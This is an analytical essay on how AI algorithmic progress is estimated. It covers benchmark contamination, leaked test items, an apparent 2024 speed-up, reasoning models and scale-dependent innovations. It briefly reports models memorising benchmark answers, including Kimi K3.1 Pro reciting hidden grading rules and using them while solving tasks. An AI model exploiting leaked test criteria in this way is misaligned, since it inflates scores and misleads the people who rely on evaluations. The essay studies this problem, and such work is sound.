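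The researchers then fine-tuned every model, which means training it further on a small dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems with solutions. The older models improved a lot, the newer ones improved little, and the newer models' lead disappeared. In the researchers' causal analysis, the remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The GSM8K result is less conclusive because, with a standard error that large, the remaining lead could still be about 6 of the original 19 points.

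The researchers also created the lead themselves by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies gained about as much as newer models had, and fine-tuning all the copies removed the difference again.

The researchers got a similar result by changing only the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the usual method checks which possible answer the model rates as the most likely continuation, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark with this method. When the researchers listed the options as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as they had on MMLU. When the researchers stopped listing the options on MMLU, the newer models' lead there vanished. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these changes, because the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models'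 lead on MMLU came mostly from being better at multiple choice rather than from knowing more.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 maths problems teaches a model both mathematics and the style of the test. The newer models may have learned the same skills from better general data, in which case the adjustment removes real progress as well as the effect of preparation. The adjustment also assumes that the fine-tuning was long enough for a model's earlier practice to stop mattering.

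Even so, a little fine-tuning may have been enough to give older models much of the algorithmic progress seen in open models between late 2022 and mid-2024. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best score achieved at each level of compute. After the adjustment, the area between the curves for older models and for all models shrank to a sixth of its size. The problem extended to newer benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues used MMLU-Pro to estimate that shared progress was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute, so some of that progress may also be preparation for the test.

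The adjustment also changed the evidence on emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability at a certain scale. The older models scored near chance on MMLU up to about 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 17 times less compute. A straight line in log compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports a similar shift on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, where fine-tuning on the full dataset moved the point of emergence below the weakest model in the study.

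Apparent emergence can therefore inflate the estimated effect of compute. A regression on unprepared models above and below 10²² FLOP will attribute the jump in scores to compute, even though training the smaller models on 64,000 examples could have produced much of it.

### Writing new questions for an old test

Another way to detect preparation is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The best-known early example is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 human-written problems modelled on GSM8K. The new problems were not harder, since human solvers got through an average of 4.36 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 of the old ones.

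Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think this is mainly because strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them before. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have kept test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone.

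If preparation raises the scores of weak models most, the reverse of the third row in the table of invented models, it makes compute look less important than it is. A model that has been prepared for a test can still have skill. Phi-2's score dropped by 6% on new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

### Leaked tests in 2026

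There is now direct evidence of leaked questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four open base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered it. A test item counted as leaked only if a model wrote out its complete question and reference answer when neither was in the input. HumanEval, in the table below, is a set of short programming problems.

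| Base model | GSM8K items leaked | HumanEval items leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Leakage varied even within mathematics, and no model reproduced any item from MATH-500. The Hy3 and DeepSeek models lost less than 1.5 points on average, so a strong score doesn't require leaked questions.

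The last column overcorrects because it marks every leaked item wrong, even though a model might have solved some of them anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but marking four fifths of the items wrong capped it at 19.9%. These figures imply that ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked items right and about 86% of the others, so the leak might account for only a few points. It could also account for far more if ERNIE had memorised many of the other items without reciting them word for word. Testing ERNIE on new questions would help distinguish these possibilities.

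The strongest proprietary models have also memorised parts of tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply a missing wrong answer in multiple-choice questions. All three reproduced it more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. A model can't deduce the exact wording of a wrong answer, so a match is good evidence of memorisation.

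The clearest case in coding is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers long used to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

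That audit proves exposure but doesn't measure how much it raised scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect by leaving out contaminated tasks. This lowered the success rates of the ten best entries by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, whose entries used older models. On SWE-bench Verified, all ten success rates fell by more than 20% on bugs in the one-to-four-hour category and by less than 10% on quicker ones. As with GSM1k, memory seems to matter most when a problem is hard for the model.

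OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, having found less contamination in it, and the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. A model that scores 80% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests that are too lenient, but others require details that the instructions never mention, so a model can pass them only by guessing or remembering those details.

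Some evidence suggests that such recall can grow between releases. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, gave all four vocal ranges used in the hidden grading tests, though the instructions contained none. When solving tasks normally, it mentioned hidden rules in 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A regression would count any points gained this way as algorithmic progress.

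### Why removing duplicate text isn't enough

Developers often search their training data for test questions and delete any matches. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites studies showing that text matching can miss paraphrased questions, and that answers can enter the training data through datasets derived from a benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that rewording a question exposes only word-for-word memorisation. Some memorisation shows up only when a model is tested on entirely new questions.

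*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more careful check, which compared each of the project's 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The check covered only the task descriptions, not the reference answers or private scoring criteria, so it wouldn't find leaked grading rules like those that Kimi K3.1 Pro listed. Checking new training tasks also can't remove what a base model has already memorised.

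Even a perfect search for test questions in the training data would miss other kinds of preparation. Zhang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.36) between how likely a model was to generate the GSM8K test questions and how much its score fell on GSM1k. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but was relatively unlikely to generate the questions. It may have learned the expected reasoning from synthetic training data instead. A developer can also save several versions of a model during training and release the one with the best benchmark score, which requires no test questions in the training data.

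### What private and real-world tests can bound

The usual reply is that newer models also do better on tests they can't have prepared for in detail. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* considers the problems in agent benchmarks introduced in 2026, such as DeepSWE and ProgramBench, unlikely to be in training data. For OpenAI's GDPval, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. In METR's randomised trial, described in the first section, people given the newer Claude model worked 1.8 times as fast. Epoch AI's newsletter essay on algorithmic progress concludes that targeting benchmarks makes progress look faster than it is, but probably not by much, because models generalise to some extent.

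New questions can turn that judgement into a rough bound. If they are as hard as the old ones and of the same type, then

gain from preparing for particular questions = gain on old questions − gain on new questions

The relevant quantity is how much more one model's score drops than another's when the tasks are changed, not the size of either drop. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both drops are large, but the changed tasks may also be harder. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank by only 2.5 points, from 8.0 to 5.5, and with 89 tasks even that change could be chance.

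The same comparison between older and newer models would bound the error in a trend. If a third of the yearly gain at fixed compute disappeared on new questions, while the estimated effect of compute stayed the same, an estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year would fall to 6^(2/3), or 3.3-fold. New questions of the same type don't bound the effect of training on the test task, though, because practice with multiple choice also helps on new multiple-choice questions.

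Combining dozens of benchmarks into one index dilutes the effect of preparing for any one of them, but not the effect of preparation that raises scores on all of them. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, a test involving images. Several Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the developers optimise for different things.

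Benchmark scores can overstate how well models do real work, which is the hardest thing to prepare for narrowly. METR (2026) had software maintainers review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. METR doesn't see this as a fundamental limit on the models, which might do better with human feedback or more help in using their abilities. To find out whether benchmarks exaggerate progress, researchers would need to give maintainers fixes from older and newer models and see whether the share they accept rises as fast as the scores.

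## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, and did reasoning models cause it?

Even if nobody ever prepared a model for a test, whether progress sped up would depend on the scale used to measure it. A speed-up means that models gained more in one year than in an earlier one, and the size of a gain depends on its units. The table shows five invented models, released a year apart, and how often each succeeds at tasks that take a person one hour. The other columns follow from METR's formula with β = 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

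| Year | Success rate | Log-odds | Time horizon | Log of time horizon in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −2.2 | 7 minutes | −2.2 |
| 1 | 25% | −1.1 | 20 minutes | −1.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.1 | 3 hours | 1.1 |
| 4 | 90% | 2.2 | 9 hours | 2.2 |

Progress speeds up and then slows down when measured in percentages, with yearly gains of 15, 25, 25 and 15 points, but it is steady when measured in log-odds. It keeps accelerating when measured in hours, because the horizon triples every year, though the logarithm of the horizon also rises steadily.

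How large an advance looks depends heavily on whether it is measured in minutes or doublings. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes

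Epoch AI sets the ECI's zero point and unit by convention, which is as harmless as choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The index also assumes a particular S-curve between capability and benchmark scores, and that curve determines which gains count as equal. On any one benchmark, going from 27% to 50% counts as much as going from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88%. Suppose we stretched the scale so that every point above 130 counted double, and stretched each benchmark's curve to match. The predicted scores would stay the same, but progress since mid-2024 would look twice as fast. Epoch AI has to choose some curve to calculate the index, but equal steps on the index aren't necessarily equal gains in ability.

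Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. He accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. A straight line that levels off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about as well as the S-curve, and ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

His more serious objection is that the index assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, we can't tell from the data whether AI progress sped up or the benchmarks changed. The benchmarks do change, because their designers choose questions that separate the current models from one another.

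Lewis thinks this might explain the apparent speed-up in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. On average, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, so they separate models of similar ability more sharply.

Lewis sees a similar change within METR's tasks. The shortest are single software actions, while most of the rest are longer projects that chain many actions together. Suppose a model's success rate on single actions rises from 90% to 95%. If a project needs 20 of them, its success rate rises from 12% to 36%. Scores could therefore start climbing faster when models move to the longer tasks, even if the underlying improvement is steady. Lewis finds that METR's trend bends at about that point. He also notes that giving Opus 4.6 full marks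 on the short tasks it failed would lower its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve would become steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

The best reply is that uneven intervals alone don't produce a sudden change of pace. A smoothly distorted scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but distortion can produce a sharp bend in 2024 only if the scale changed that year. Lewis's general argument therefore depends on his specific claim about new benchmarks. He calls his evidence for that claim far from conclusive, since slopes would also rise if new benchmarks separated models better and the index correctly accounted for this. Also, if the time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, starts doubling every four months instead of every seven, that matters to anyone who wants those tasks done, whatever happens to "true" capability.

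A sharp bend and a gentle curve look much alike when there are only a dozen or two record-setting models, which weakens the reply. An obvious test is to recalculate the index using only older benchmarks. Lewis didn't try this, and points out that dropping benchmarks adds noise, so the bend might disappear even if it was real.

### The evidence for a break

In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the models that set records. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year up to about April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. They also found that capability predicts time horizons fairly well:

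log of time horizon = 3.69 × capability − 4.58

This formula gives doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months for the two slopes. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed a similar drop in METR's data, from about 7 months to about 4.

But the method raises many false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data, where it usually caught a real doubling of pace within two or three months. When there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose we thought an acceleration was as likely as not, and the method never missed a real one. A positive result would then raise the probability only from 50% to 72%. (On the real data the result fell just short of positive, because Ho and colleagues had set the threshold at a twofold speed-up.)

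Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 17 record-setting models released up to December 2025. Before 8 April 2024, the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year, and after that date it rose by 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1-fold. Two straight lines scored better than one in 80–90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. The same kind of analysis of METR's time horizon found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so this analysis couldn't show whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually.

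### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A few months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that shoots off to infinity on a particular date. It used four metrics:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of maths benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools

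A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted data that hadn't been used to fit it. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors in predicting later ones. It then added the next model and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to focus on errors over the following six months. It also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the data, changed which curve predicted best.

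Frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted the data best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't show whether the change was sudden. On WeirdML, the fourth metric, a single straight line predicted best, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

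These three results are not independent. The maths index shares benchmarks with the ECI, and all three metrics lean towards maths and programming. The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had been important. Its success is good evidence that the pace changed around mid-2024, but little evidence of the cause.

Progress on maths and coding tests therefore seems likely to have sped up, probably by a factor of about two. There is much less evidence about other kinds of work.

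### Has progress sped up again?

The index has mostly kept to its faster trend. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, based on records up to June 2026, rises by 14 points a year and predicts a score of 165.8 for mid-September. The leading model at that point, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

If one unit of capability is about 24 ECI points, the formula above implies that a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to the time horizon doubling every 3.8 months, which is close to METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. But the underlying measurements have become less certain. The website Globaia reports a horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026, and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

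Later index scores are harder to compare with the old trend because Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). A change of method can shift the scores even if the AI models stay the same.

Some people also claimed that progress accelerated a second time in early 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, was cautious. One sign was a single result on agentic tasks, which might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers couldn't sustain. METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had doubled again, but that conclusion depends on the company's internal models, as the first section explained.

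### Did the speed-up begin before reasoning models?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's best estimate of when the speed-up began. The 90% interval for that estimate runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so all of it falls before the release. This looks like strong evidence that reasoning models didn't start the speed-up.

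However, Epoch AI's method tends to date a break too early if the change began with a jump, because it requires the two lines to meet. For example, Epoch AI has separate trends for reasoning models and other models. When the first reasoning model came out on 12 September 2024, the reasoning trend was already 4.7 points higher than the other trend and was rising 7.8 points a year faster. The two lines, extended backwards, cross seven months earlier, in early February. An estimated break in April is therefore compatible with a real change in September.

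The scores of conventional models are better evidence that something else was also happening. Here are some of the records they set, from Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

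The record barely moved in the first year and then rose by 11 points in the second. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for conventional models is an average over both years. The faster pace began before September, since the record rose by 3.5 points between February and June 2024, a rate of about 11 points a year. Conventional models were therefore already improving at a rate more than halfway between the old pace of 6 points a year and the new one of 14.

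This argument depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If the true value is near the bottom of that range, conventional models improved by several points in the first year. Some of the later conventional models may also have benefited from reasoning research, for example by being trained on the outputs of unreleased reasoning models. Still, the data are some evidence that reasoning models added to a speed-up that was already under way.

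### What else changed in 2024?

Developers made several changes around the time they introduced reasoning models. They began using more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. They also let models use much more computation while answering, built new training data such as problems with checkable answers, and spent more money overall. Epoch AI says that its split between reasoning and other models isn't clean, because several of these changes happened within a few months.

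Epoch AI's labels don't help much in determining whether reasoning models sped up progress. For simplicity, Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so every model in its data from March 2025 onwards has that label. Any other lasting change from that period would produce the same pattern.

Comparing different kinds of tasks gives a better clue to the cause. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in maths and programming, and these are the areas where Epoch AI found a speed-up. It found none on WeirdML, whose restrictive set-up has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning was a major cause, but Lewis's explanation predicts it too, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope. A better test would follow several tasks whose answers are hard to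 check, using benchmarks that stayed the same from 2023 to 2026.

AI systems that help with research can't have caused the start of the speed-up. As Popst points out in a comment on the Alignment Forum, the change came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were much use to researchers at AI companies.

Popst suggests instead that developers were rapidly scaling up new methods from a very low base, which would make the speed-up temporary. Epoch AI's notes on training compute illustrate how fast this could happen. Epoch estimated that reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much compute as the main training run. For Grok 4, released three months later, xAI's launch presentation implied 100%. Going from 1% to 10% raises total training compute by only 9%, but going from 10% to 100% raises it by 82%, so developers can't keep scaling up with such small increases in the total. As of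 September 2026, however, progress on the index hadn't slowed.

### How much did reasoning training add?

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, that reasoning models brought a compute-equivalent gain of roughly ten, meaning that a conventional model would need about ten times as much training compute to do as well.

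Estimating a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how much better reasoning models score than similar conventional ones, and how much extra training compute would normally produce the same improvement. Either figure can be wrong, because the models may differ in more than their reasoning training and, as earlier sections showed, the usual effect of compute is uncertain. The estimate also leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer each question.

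We can roughly convert the tenfold figure into ECI points using the LLaMA slopes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Ten times more compute is worth about 9 points, or 7 to 11 depending on the model family. We can then compare this with related pairs of models in Epoch AI's data. We calculated the last column ourselves, and its ranges reflect only the differences between the LLaMA slopes.

| Conventional model | Reasoning model | Difference in ECI | Compute-equivalent gain |
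|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 6.6 | 5× (4–10) |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 5.7 | 4× (3–7) |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 5.5 | 4× (3–7) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 1.0 | 1.3× (1.2–1.4) |

Three of the four pairs suggest a gain of about four- or fivefold on a broad set of benchmarks, which is lower than Ho and Berg's figure but not drastically lower. The gain is probably larger on maths alone.

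These pairs are the index data's closest comparison of the same base model with and without reasoning training, but they aren't controlled experiments. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, but their later training data also differed. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Kimi K2, so it may include other improvements. A conventional model may also have learned from a reasoning model, in which case the gap between them would understate the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 137.1, so the conventional version closed 60% of the gap to R1 in three months.

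### The jump and the faster trend

A gain of about six points is enough to explain the lead that reasoning models had when they first appeared, but not why they kept improving faster afterwards. To explain that, we'd need to know how good conventional models would have become if developers had kept prioritizing them.

If conventional models had kept improving at 6 points a year after February 2025, their record would have been about 144 by June 2026, 18 points below the reasoning trend. At 11 points a year, their rate over the preceding year, it would have been about 151, or 11 points below. So reasoning models could have contributed anywhere from 11 to 18 points, before considering that developers would otherwise have spent the money on something else. A single gain of six points covers between a third and just over half of the gap. The rest would have to come from later improvements in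 reasoning training, or from other advances that happened to appear in reasoning models.

A controlled experiment could answer part of this question by separating the effect of reasoning training from the effects of the base model, extra training compute and longer answers. Researchers would make two copies of one base model. They would give one copy reasoning training and the other the same amount of extra compute for ordinary training, on the same problems where possible. They would then test both copies with the same limit on compute per answer, and again with a much higher limit.

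To study the faster trend, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with base models from several years and with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. If the same reasoning training produced larger gains on newer base models, better base models would be part of the explanation. If the gains grew only with more reinforcement learning, the trend would depend on developers continuing to scale it up. These experiments still wouldn't show what the companies would have invented if reasoning training had failed.

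## Is there a single rate of algorithmic progress?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress describe an innovation with one number, such as the tenfold gain from reasoning training. This assumes that the innovation saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, such an innovation would shift the line left without changing its slope.

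But an innovation can also make the line steeper. Its compute-equivalent gain then grows with the amount of compute, so the innovation is scale-dependent. Developers get some of the benefit when they adopt it and more each time they train a larger model, even if nobody invents anything else. If the most important innovations are like this, small and large developers have experienced different rates of progress, and some of the progress that seems to come from new inventions comes from scaling up.

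### The gain as a function of compute

The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an experimental study by Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT. They write the compute-equivalent gain as a function of training compute, f(C), where a newer method trained with compute C/f(C) performs as well as an older one trained with C. If an innovation only shifts the line, f(C) is the same at every C.

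The researchers trained small language models of two kinds, Transformers and LSTMs. An LSTM, the standard design before the Transformer, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. The losses closely followed these curves:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7/C⁰·⁰⁶⁷

modern Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2/C⁰·⁰⁹³

An LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP has a loss of 4.78. Setting the second formula equal to 4.78 gives C = 7.4 × 10¹⁵, so the Transformer needs about a fourteenth of the compute, and f(10¹⁷) is about 14. The same steps for any C give

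f(C) = 0.00024 × C⁰·²⁸

The exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. If the two curves fell equally fast, the exponent would be zero and f would be constant.

We can also start from the Transformer and ask how much more compute an LSTM would need to match it. This gives larger numbers, as the table shows.

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM used this much | Gain if the Transformer used this much |
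|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 3.7× | 6.2× |
| 10¹⁷ | 14× | 37× |
| 10²² | 340× | 3,200× |

Gundlach's team define f(C) the first way, but their totals for whole periods match the fitted curves only when calculated the second way. The last row extrapolates both curves far beyond the experiments.

### Small gains that don't multiply

To see what individual innovations contribute, the team ablated a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older one. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

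The gains were modest. A normalisation step keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and moving it earlier gave a gain of 1.87×. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made less than 5% difference.

Multiplying the separate gains overstates their combined effect. Reversing four changes at once removed a gain of only 1.33×, although the separate estimates multiply to about 3.5×. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the combined gain was 7.9×, while the separate gains multiply to 21.7×. The researchers suggest that components from the same period work well together, so one old part in a modern model performs unusually badly. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain. When they compared individual training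 runs instead of fitted curves, the combined gain from the four changes was 2.7×, much closer to 3.5×.

The team then included other studies' estimates for innovations it hadn't tested: threefold for better datasets, 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period, 2012 to 2023, almost 300 times as much.

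### Two innovations that grow with scale

Extrapolating to larger training runs closes most of that gap. Gundlach's team use a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for 2023, a figure taken from a trend line through notable models. They estimate that, at that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers increased efficiency 352-fold.

The other innovation that Gundlach's team found to be strongly scale-dependent is a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. The Chinchilla team showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach's team used the Chinchilla scaling law to calculate the benefit of this change, without running new experiments. Their formula gives a gain of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 46 at 10²⁵.

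All the remaining innovations together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three factors gives a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total, with 72% from the switch to Transformers alone. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, and corresponds to 2.1-fold progress a year.

These figures are from the current version of the study. Articles about the first version quote larger totals. For example, Epoch AI's newsletter essay gives a total of more than 20,000-fold, but this isn't directly comparable with 3,360-fold because it is for a larger training run of 10²³ FLOP.

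The totals also depend on what developers would otherwise have done. The Chinchilla correction yields a 46-fold gain only if they would have kept following the 2020 advice up to 10²⁵ FLOP. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers found the mistake fairly soon after it began to matter. If so, even without the Chinchilla paper they would probably have found it before wasting that much compute, and the gain from the paper would be much smaller.

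For small models, progress was far slower. Gundlach's team estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all algorithmic innovations together may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement they would expect from ten years of Moore's law. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using the first version's figures. From 2017 to 2025, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 7 months at the growing frontier, but every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

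### Progress relative to what?

With scale-dependent innovations, the measured rate also depends on which older method we compare new models with. Gundlach's team imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built in the same way but trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at twofold, a growth rate of 0%.

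Both rates are correct. On the fitted curves above, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, so it grows 63% a year only if compute grows about 3.5-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, so would the advantage, but a forecaster who saw only the 63% figure might expect progress to continue even though nobody was improving the method.

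The zero relies on the doubtful assumption that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage over dense models grows with compute, exceeding sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a well-chosen design. To check this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. That comparison supports the sevenfold figure but covers only one scale. Forethought cites another study that estimates a twentyfold advantage at just 10²⁰ FLOP, so the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

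If the advantage grows, the series of models would also show progress relative to dense Transformers. But that progress would depend on rising compute too, which would strengthen the case for scale-dependence.

### When the calendar stands in for compute

Scale-dependence can bias a regression that relates capability to compute and release date. Suppose an old method gains 0.2 units of capability from each tenfold increase in compute, and a new one gains 0.4. Developers switch to the new method, nobody invents anything else, and compute keeps growing tenfold a year. Capability then rises by 0.4 units a year, entirely because of larger training runs.

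Now suppose the sample includes both methods, and a regression with only one slope estimates it at 0.3. The regression attributes 0.3 units of the yearly rise to compute and the remaining 0.1 to the date, the only other variable. Algorithms then appear to improve 2.2-fold a year (10^(0.1/0.3)), even though they aren't improving.

The years before the switch have the opposite effect, because capability was then rising by only 0.2 units a year. The overall error depends on the number of models of each kind in the sample and their release dates. The regression would also spread any immediate benefit of the switch over many years, so one invention would look like steady progress.

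Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation uses the same exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, so it could contain this error. Byrnes thinks their estimated halving time of about eight months is mostly an artefact of this error. A commenter on his essay objected that the data include many models from after 2018 that vary in date and compute, so the regression should find no progress if newer models were no better than older ones with the same compute. This argument holds for a sample containing only Transformers, but adding LSTMs can still distort the shared slope.

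The estimates based on LLaMA families largely avoid the problem, because all those models are Transformers. They still imply that algorithms and data improved severalfold a year, so the switch from LSTMs can't be the main explanation for fast recent progress. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, writes in his essay for Epoch AI that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He argues that innovations that help only at larger scale can't easily explain this, and thinks better data are a more likely cause.

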